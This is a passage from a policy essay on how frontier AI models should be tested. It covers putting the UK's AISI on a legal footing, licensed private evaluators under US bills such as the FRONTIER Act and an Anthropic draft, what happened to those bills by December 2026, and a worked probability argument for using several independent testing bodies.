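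Parliament could instead establish AISI in law without giving it powers over companies. A short law could require the government to maintain the institute, publish its budget and let its head report directly to Parliament. AISI would keep its cooperative relationship with developers, and ministers would find it harder to close the institute quietly. This seems the better first step because it would protect AISI from the government without making it a regulator before anyone has decided what rules it should enforce.

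### Licensed private evaluators

Several American proposals would have private organisations do much of the testing. The Great American AI Act, a draft released in June, would have CAISI license "independent verification organizations". Cybersecurity Dive reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to hire one to audit their compliance with transparency rules, though they wouldn't have to follow its recommendations.

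Obernolte, the Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues put similar ideas into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. They introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage (PolicyRisk, *FRONTIER Act*).

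Anthropic circulated its own draft in October. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department would need a federal court order to block a model. This would check a minister who wanted to punish a disfavoured company, but going to court could also delay action in an emergency.

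Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law. Anthropic replied that it would reconsider the risk thresholds and revise the part that overrides state laws. The company had an interest in the result because it was helping to design the inspection of its own products.

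Private evaluators could pay more than a ministry and hire more quickly. But if developers choose and pay their evaluators, an evaluator that finds too many problems may lose the next contract. The government could reduce this danger by assigning evaluators and charging developers a standard fee. The threat of losing a licence would also help, provided the centre had enough staff to notice poor work.

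The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, questioned the need for such a market in comments on a related framework. It argued that with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than an industry built from scratch. But they would need more capacity, because CAISI has averaged about two assessments a month, and five developers each releasing a model every two months would need 2.5 a month. The framework would let a developer launch a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so even a small staff shortage could leave some models untested.

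The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a different complaint from industry critics, who object to the House draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements. The objection has some force, because more evaluators would mean more people with access to company secrets. But it supports strict security rules more than it supports letting developers evaluate their own systems.

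### What happened to the bills

None of these proposals was law by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were also discussing a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. That month a coalition of campaign groups asked the Senate for government-set standards and mandatory independent audits in a letter published by ARI (2026).

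The White House preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, company leaders signed a safety accord with President Trump, who wanted "tremendous self-policing". Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. More than half of voters said in an exit poll that AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found the new majority's plans unclear. Some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from them.

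### Are several bodies safer than one?

Several testing bodies can protect the public from one body's mistakes or silence, but only if no single event can disable them all. If three bodies each have a 20% chance of failing to report a dangerous model, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three fail is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If there is also a 10% chance that developers refuse access to all three at once, the chance that all three fail rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 10.7%.

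A fourth body that also relied on developers' consent would reduce this only to about 10.1%. One that could demand access, but was otherwise equally unreliable, would reduce it to about 2.1%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the AI Office could be valuable even with a small staff. The four other bodies in the table all need permission to test an unreleased model. Similarly, another think tank with the same main donor as GovAI and RAND's AI centre would add less protection than one with different funding.

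Duplication has already been useful. AISI kept publishing results for American models while CAISI's reports were on hold, and the national institutes caught a scoring error by comparing their work. But it takes time from people who are hard to replace. If a full test takes ten people two weeks, three separate tests of one model take 60 person-weeks instead of 20. Developers also have to support each team, and more outsiders see their secrets. If the tests happen one after another, the launch may have to wait, or the last team may not finish before it.

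Testers could avoid much of this extra work by repeating only some of the tests. Suppose one body tests 30 models a year and finds serious problems in three. A second body could retest those three, plus three chosen at random from the 27 that passed, for a total of six extra tests instead of 30. The random checks matter because a developer will probably challenge a false alarm, while nobody has much reason to question a mistaken pass.
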